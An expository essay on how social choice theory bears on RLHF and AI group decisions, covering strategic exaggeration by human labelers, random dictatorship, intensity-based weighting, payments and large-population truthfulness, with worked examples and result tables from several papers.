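Wojtowicz and colleagues find that pooled RLHF already behaves much like a random dictatorship, a system that answers each question by picking a labeler at random and copying that labeler's choice. If the training comparisons are of the same kinds as the decisions the model will face, the trained model gives everyone the same welfare as that system would. If labelers always choose the side they prefer, the system follows the vote shares, so honesty is each labeler's best strategy.

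Honesty is no longer a labeler's best strategy when their choices vary and the training method treats that variation as a sign of weak preference. Somebody who mildly prefers short responses might choose the shorter one 60% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula expects. Choosing it every time would move the model further toward what they want. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that labelers always benefit from exaggerating all their weights by the same factor, and that a larger factor always benefits them more. This is hardly a lie in the everyday sense, since the labeler still names the response they prefer. But if everyone does it, the pooled choices contain no information about intensity, and the model ends up close to a random dictatorship. Strategic voters similarly stop using the middle scores in score voting.

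In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, labelers who never waver do best by answering truthfully, whereas two of the five labelers in the Borda example gained by claiming that *c* was better than *b*. The results differ because the developer uses the scores differently. In the Borda example, the developer picks the response with the most wins, so a false claim about *b* and *c* does not hurt the labeler while *c* stays behind. In the model, the system will later have to choose between *b* and *c* itself, and the lie makes it choose *c* more often. Training a chatbot to produce the highest-scoring responses it can is closer to the Borda example. The truthfulness result therefore applies best to systems that repeatedly choose between two given options and imitate the labelers' vote shares.

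### Four sets of real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues computed how different ways of combining preferences would affect real people, using four datasets of pairwise choices. In the kidney data, people chose which of two patients should get a transplant. The food data come from 19 stakeholders in 412 Food Rescue, a programme that distributes donated food. Moral Machine is an online survey about which group of people or animals should survive an accident. In the Community Alignment data, more than 3,000 people in five countries made over 200,000 comparisons between chatbot responses, and the analysis kept the 2,387 people with at least 20 answers.

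The table shows how well a person's fitted weights predicted choices left out of the fitting. For Moral Machine, this test used a random sample of 200 people.

| Data | People in the test | Comparisons per person | Features | Choices predicted correctly | People mostly disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 77 | 480 | 5 | 87.8% | how much features matter |
| Food distribution | 19 | 45 | 7 | 79.5% | how much features matter |
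| Moral Machine | 200 | 69 | 20 | 60.1% | which direction is better |
| Community Alignment | 2,387 | 57 | 15 | 74.5% | which direction is better |

In all four collections, a truthful random dictatorship that gave each labeler an equal chance of deciding lost a limited fraction of the best total welfare. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger. The worst case, in which a few people care intensely and everyone else mildly disagrees, did not arise. When labelers' choices were nearly deterministic, welfare differed less from person to person under random dictatorship than under the other methods. But on the Community Alignment data, maximizing total welfare, pooling the comparisons as in RLHF, and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than random choices would have.

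Wojtowicz and colleagues' method can prevent this by maximizing total welfare without letting anyone's welfare fall below a chosen floor. On the same data, the floor lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for the decrease. But the method gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor, so a person could try to get that weight by reporting preferences that make the planned model look harmful to them. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not claim that the method is truthful.

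The reliability of these results depends on the fitted weights. For Moral Machine, the predictions were worse than the 60% suggests. Their average log loss, a measure that penalizes confident errors, was about 1.0, which is worse than the 0.69 that would result from giving every choice a probability of one half. Those individual weights are therefore a poor basis for estimating anyone's welfare. The kidney weights are much better, but people who saw the same question again still gave a different answer 6.9% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, such reversals are evidence of weak preference, though they might also come from inattention.

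None of this shows whether labelers misreport. The calculations assume the recorded choices are honest. Some food-rescue stakeholders may have had reasons to misreport, but the analysis does not test whether they did. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that labelers might distort their answers to spread views they favour, and support this with worked examples and proofs, not observed cases. They also mention methods that limit the damage when somebody has altered a fraction of the comparisons, whatever the motive. A labeler who is one of thousands and is paid by the task has very little to gain from lying. The motive is stronger for an organized group, or for a few experts whose answers decide how a model handles a sensitive subject.

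### When models learn from their own selected output

Feedback also affects later models, because developers train new systems partly on text that earlier ones generated and people chose to share. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study this cycle in *The Alignment Game* and claim that honesty is a dominant strategy in it. In each round, the Owner, representing the developer, selects some of the model's outputs, with better-liked outputs more likely to be selected, and trains the next model on them. The Public then selects from the new model's outputs by upvoting and sharing, and these are added to the training data for later rounds.

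According to the paper's theorems, the cycle eventually leaves only the outputs the Owner likes best, and among those only the ones the Public likes best. If so, honesty is a dominant strategy, because the Owner is a dictator and the Public only chooses among the Owner's tied favourites. If the Owner has a single favourite, the Public has no influence.

The claim therefore assumes that the Owner's selection takes complete priority over the Public's. It isn't clear that the theoretical model justifies even the small role it gives the Public. Falahati and colleagues simplify the training by assuming that each new language model exactly reproduces the Owner's latest selection. Taken literally, this means the Public's choices could affect the next language model only in some other way. In a simulation with GPT-2, an early language model, the Owner wanted responses of 3 or 4 words and the Public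 wanted 5 or 6. The average settled at about 4 words, as the theorem predicts, but both sides selected according to their real preferences, so the simulation did not test whether lying would have helped.

The theorem also covers only preferences about the final result. A participant who cares about the models released along the way can gain by overstating a preference, because a larger reported reward makes the favoured outputs spread faster.

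If both selections fed equally into each new model, exaggeration could also change the final result. When the Owner and the Public each select from large pools, an output's share grows in every round in proportion to e raised to the sum of its two reported rewards, so the output with the highest sum takes over. Suppose the Owner values *a*, *b* and *c* at 2, 1.5 and 0, and the Public values them at 0, 1.2 and 2. The sums are 2, 2.7 and 2, so *b* takes over and the Owner gets 1.5. If the Owner reported 3 for *a*, *a* would take over and the Owner would get 2. The Public could respond by reporting 4 for *c*, and both would then have the same motive to exaggerate as the couple choosing a restaurant.

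## AI systems that weight people by stated intensity

An AI system that makes decisions for a group could ask people how strongly they feel and give more weight to those who care more. Suppose an assistant has to choose between two meeting places, A and B, for a team of five. Each person scores both places from 0 to 10, and the assistant picks the one with the higher total. Three people mildly prefer A, valuing it at 6 and B at 4. The other two strongly prefer B, valuing it at 9 and A at 1. If everyone is honest, B wins by 30 to 20, but the three who prefer A could make it win by scoring A 10 and B 0.

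| Who exaggerates | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 30 | B |
| One of the three who prefer A | 24 | 26 | B |
| Two of the three who prefer A | 28 | 22 | A |
| All five | 30 | 20 | A |

If two of A's three supporters exaggerate, all three gain 2 points each, and the other two people lose 8 each. If the losers exaggerate too, A still wins by 26 to 24. Exaggerating carries no risk, since a wider gap can only help the place a person prefers. If everybody exaggerates, each place gets 10 points per supporter, and the assistant is in effect taking a majority vote.

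### The case for asking anyway

Developers have good reason to want to know how strongly labelers prefer a response, because most chatbot training records only which of two responses they prefer. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows how much this leaves out. Suppose one version of a chatbot corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another has slightly better style on two other prompts. The second wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement 0.2, the first is far better.

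Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only choices between responses can always find the best model. Their proof takes two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers might agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Both developers would have the same data, so any method would choose the same model for both, and that model would be wrong for one of them.

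The Bradley–Terry–Luce formula does not solve this problem, because it infers strength of preference from how consistently people choose. Nearly everyone prefers a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerous errors, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally important.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labelers for their willingness to pay, the most they would happily spend to get the better response rather than the worse one. Five labelers did this for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. Some answers measured the improvement against a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. The labelers said that giving a number took roughly 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. One pair with a high value, 6.34, consisted of a full answer about data structures and a response that contained only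 an error code.

Three experiments compared training on these amounts with direct preference optimization, a common method that adjusts a chatbot to fit people's choices without a separate reward model. In the first, labelers judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the labeler's preferred model in 90% of 401 tests, compared with 83% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 tests. The reported percentages imply that training on amounts matched the labeler's preference in 32 of these and training on choices did in 4, while the labeler was indifferent in the other 12.

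This is good evidence that a person's amounts for separate prompts roughly add up to their overall preference. The result may somewhat overstate how well they add up, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several experimental setups and expanded the one that looked promising.

The second experiment replaced people with a reward model that gave every response an exact score. Training on the differences between scores gave 50% higher average reward than training only on which response scored higher. This shows how much intensities can help if a developer can get them without noise or exaggeration.

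The third experiment trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the labelers' real answers.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the better response differs in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where it differs in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
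| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts made the model right more often where labelers thought it mattered, but not overall. The size of this advantage is uncertain because only the first experiment has reported standard errors, and the gap in the first row of the table depends heavily on one training setting. One other value of that setting gave 50% against 65%, and another gave 34% for both methods.

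The amounts had no consequences for the labelers. Whitfill and Slocum collected no money and paid the labelers about $15 an hour, with bonuses for accuracy. They cite research that found no major difference between the amounts people state and the amounts they give when real money is involved. This suggests that people can guess what they would pay. It is less relevant to whether they would inflate the amount to get the outcome they wanted, and these labelers had no particular reason to care which model resulted.

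Whitfill and Slocum also say that they want to optimize the developer's preference, which the labelers help to measure, rather than combine the preferences of different people. In voting theory terms, the developer is a dictator, so a truthful rule is available. A developer who used the same questions to settle disagreements among users would face a different problem. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows that finding the best outcome requires intensities, but Hylland's shows that people with conflicting interests will not always report them honestly to a rule that uses them and respects unanimity.

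### Adding scores, with or without rescaling

With only two options, as in the five-person example, no truthful rule can use the sizes of the gaps. With three or more, Hylland's theorem rules out adding up scores. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, also prove that cardinal voting rules cannot be strategy-proof. They take this as support for a view the economist Kenneth Arrow expressed in 1951, that we can find out which of two options somebody prefers by letting them choose, but have no reliable way to find out how strongly they prefer it.

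Training a neural network to combine the scores would not avoid the problem. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review voting rules learned from data. They point out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to a learned rule that involves no randomness, has no dictator and can choose any of three or more options. Training can make successful manipulation rarer but cannot eliminate it.

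If the assistant first rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, the choice between two places becomes a truthful majority vote, which A wins by 3 to 2.

If we add a third place, C, that everybody values at 0, the rescaled scores can reflect intensity again. The scores for A, B and C are 1, 0.67 and 0 for the three people who prefer A, and 0.11, 1 and 0 for the other two. If everyone is honest, B wins by 4 to about 3.2. If two of the three people who prefer A score B at 0, B's total falls to about 2.7 and A wins.

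Whitfill and Slocum rescale differently, dividing each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This would help with incentives if the labelers had a stake in the result, because doubling every amount would gain a labeler nothing, and raising one amount would shrink the effect of the labeler's other amounts. When a labeler's amounts for and against balance out, the rescaling fixes the sum of their squares, as the credit limit in quadratic voting does. It therefore has the same advantages, and the same drawback for people who always have a lot at stake.

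### Reading intensity from conduct

An AI system might infer intensity from behaviour instead of asking about it, for example from how forcefully people write or how often they come back to complain. If people can choose this behaviour freely, it works as a ballot. Gibbard's 1973 theorem on game forms allows messages of any kind, so it covers such a system if the system is deterministic. If the system gives more weight to people who write angry messages, the three who mildly prefer A can write angry messages too.

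Systems that use chance have the same problem. If everyone in such a system has a dominant strategy, then by the revelation principle a strategy-proof rule that asks people for their utilities can produce the same results. If that rule satisfies unanimity, it must be a random dictatorship.

Behaviour can still be informative if people do not know that it affects their influence. But this may not last, because people who learn how the system works have a reason to change it. An and Du describe two similar cases. In repeated auctions, bidders can change their bids to influence the rules the seller uses later. On platforms with automatic moderation, users rewrite their posts to get past the filter.

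The theorems assume that all messages are equally easy to send, which is false if the behaviour takes effort. Suppose each team member has one vote, and anyone who fills in a tedious form gets a second. Filling in the form is as unpleasant as losing 3 points. The three people who prefer A would each gain at most 2 points if A won, so none of them fills it in. The other two each have 8 points at stake, and each does best to fill in the form whatever the other does. B therefore wins by 4 votes to 3.

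Filling in the form works like a payment, except that nobody receives it. It uses up 6 points of the group's welfare and leaves 24, still more than the 20 from a majority vote. However, it is fair only if everyone finds the form equally burdensome. People who have little free time or find writing difficult would have to give up more to show that they care, just as poorer people do when the payment is money.

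### Charges, rations and records

Actual payments remove another assumption of Hylland's theorem, that reports affect only which option the group gets. Suppose each point in the five-person example is worth a dollar. B's supporters would gain $16 in total if B won, and A's supporters would gain $6 if A won, so the group chooses B. Under the charges devised by Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, nobody pays, because no one person's honest report changes the result.

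The charges stop one person from gaining by a false claim, but they do not protect against two people who lie together. If two of the three people who prefer A each claim a gain of 20 instead of 2, A wins by 42 to 16. A would still win by 22 to 16 if either one of them had not taken part, so neither pays anything. An AI system that took reports from thousands of strangers would have trouble telling an organized group from people who happened to agree.

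The charges can also exceed the benefit of choosing the better option. Suppose each supporter of B would gain 4 instead of 8, so B wins by 8 to 6. Each of them changes the result and pays 2, so the group loses 4 in charges and keeps a net gain of 4. A majority vote would have chosen A, for a gain of 6 with no charges. According to *Why Voting?*, a strategy-proof rule that treats everyone alike cannot return any of the money to the participants, so this waste is unavoidable. The only such rules under which the group never loses money are qualified majority votes, which require a fixed level of support. If the company that runs the AI system kept the charges, it would earn money from close disagreements among its users.

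Rationing strong claims, as in the schemes of Jackson and Sonnenschein, gives up strategy-proofness and makes honesty best only on average. It suits an assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions for the same team, because people can save their strong claims for later decisions. But the assistant would have to recognize each person from one decision to the next. That isn't possible when developers pool feedback without names, and somebody with three accounts could make three times as many strong claims.

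The remaining option is to use evidence of people's stakes that they cannot fake. Suppose the team's travel records show that the wrong meeting place adds about four times as much travel for each supporter of B as for each supporter of A. The assistant could then count each B supporter's vote four times, and B would win by 8 votes to 3. This is a truthful weighted majority vote, like the rules that Azrieli and Kim studied. The theorems allow it because they restrict how a rule can respond to reports, and these weights come from the travel records.

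With three or more places, Hylland's theorem still applies to whatever people report. For any given set of records, a strategy-proof rule that satisfies unanimity must be a random dictatorship. The records can determine each person's chance of being drawn, so they could give the two people with long journeys a higher chance, but the rule still could not respond to how much either of them claims to like a second choice.

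Records show people's circumstances but not their feelings, so somebody who dreads A for a reason that no record shows would get no extra weight. If people can hide records but not forge them, only those with high stakes will show theirs. The system could then treat a missing record as a sign of a low stake, but this would be unfair to people who never had the right documents. The people who decide which records count also have a lot of control over the outcome.

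### Does exaggeration matter in a large group?

One objection is that few people would bother to exaggerate. Suppose the five-person example describes a large population, with 60% mildly preferring A and 40% strongly preferring B. If the same share of each side exaggerates, B still wins as long as that share is below one half. A system that adds up scores can therefore choose the better option even when many people exaggerate, if that option is far better than the other.

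When a decision is closer, a smaller share of people exaggerating can change it. If the supporters of B value the places at 7 and 3 instead of 9 and 1, B is still better in total, but A wins once more than one person in six exaggerates. We can't estimate the likely share from Whitfill and Slocum's data, because their labelers had no reason to exaggerate. The share might also rise suddenly if many people let software write their requests, since one developer's decision could then change thousands of reports.

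When only some people exaggerate, the exaggerators with the weakest preferences gain the most influence. Claiming 10 for one option and 0 for the other makes a mild supporter of A count five times as much as an honest report would, but a strong supporter of B only a quarter more. Honest people with strong preferences lose the most, because someone who has 8 points at stake and says so counts for less than someone who has 2 at stake and claims 10. A developer who weights people by intensity to protect those who care deeply might therefore end up favouring those who know how the system works.

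When millions of people report their preferences, one report hardly matters, so an individual has little reason to lie, but under some rules a group can still gain by lying together. Hellwig (2021), in *Social Choice in Large Populations with Single-Peaked Preferences*, models a population so large that no individual can affect the result. Every rule that treats people alike is then strategy-proof for individuals, but not every such rule is strategy-proof for groups. If five million people used the assistant's rule, one person's exaggeration would not change the result, but just over 1.25 million of the three million who prefer A could make A win by exaggerating together.

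People can also change the result without any coordination. *Threshold Strategy-Proofness* studies votes on quantities, such as budgets, where people's satisfaction changes smoothly with the outcome. Among rules that treat voters alike, the gain from a false vote becomes small in large groups exactly when each voter's influence becomes small. Averaging the votes does especially well by this standard. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a budget between 0 and 100, where 600 want 60 and 400 want 30. If everyone votes honestly, the average is 48, and one person who votes 100 instead of 60 raises it by only 0.04. But if all 600 vote 100 and all 400 vote 0, the average is 60, which is exactly what the majority wanted, and no individual could do better by changing their vote.

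Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, propose approximate truthfulness as a useful second-best for designing markets. Under their criterion, honesty must be the best strategy for anyone who treats a market's prices as beyond their control. In a large enough market, a person can then expect to gain almost nothing by lying. This expected gain is an average over what other people might report, so the gain could be larger for some combinations of reports. Hylland and Zeckhauser's market for rooms fits the idea well, because one student among hundreds can barely move the prices.

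The criterion is much less reassuring for group decisions. In the room market, a student's report determines which lottery that student gets. Someone who overstates their liking for a room may get a lottery they like less, so they have a positive reason to be honest. In a vote, everyone gets the same result, and any one person's chance of changing it shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Adding up scores therefore meets the criterion, which requires only that lying bring no more than a tiny gain. But honest scoring has no advantage over exaggeration, and an extreme ballot is better for the voter whenever a single ballot does matter.

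*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) argues that all the usual definitions of truthfulness for large markets share a weakness, which is that they limit what each person could gain by lying and assume that people will accept a nearly optimal strategy. The paper's stronger standard requires that, in a large market, honesty is very likely to be exactly the best strategy for everyone at once.

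Assuming that voters know little about each other does not help much either if honesty must still be exactly optimal. In *Manipulation in Elections* (2011), each voter treats the others' preferences as random draws from some distribution. With three or more options, any rule that is truthful under this assumption, treats voters alike, and never chooses an option that everyone likes less than another must still be a random dictatorship. The result must require honesty to be optimal under many different distributions, because the Borda count meets these conditions when all rankings are equally likely.

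Developers who train a decision rule by machine learning can try to measure how far it is from being truthful. An and Du describe a common measure called regret, the most a person could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. Training then penalizes rules with high regret. In the five-person example, regret is zero when everyone is honest, because one exaggerator can only bring the totals to 24 and 26. A test that started from honest reports would therefore show no problem with the rule. But once one supporter of A exaggerates, either of the other two could gain 2 points by doing the same.

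Regret is also hard to measure, because a computer has to search for the most profitable lie and may not find it. An and Du report that weak searches underestimate regret, so a rule can seem truthful during training and fail when someone searches harder for a profitable lie. Tools exist for proving that a trained rule is truthful, but so far they work only in restricted settings.
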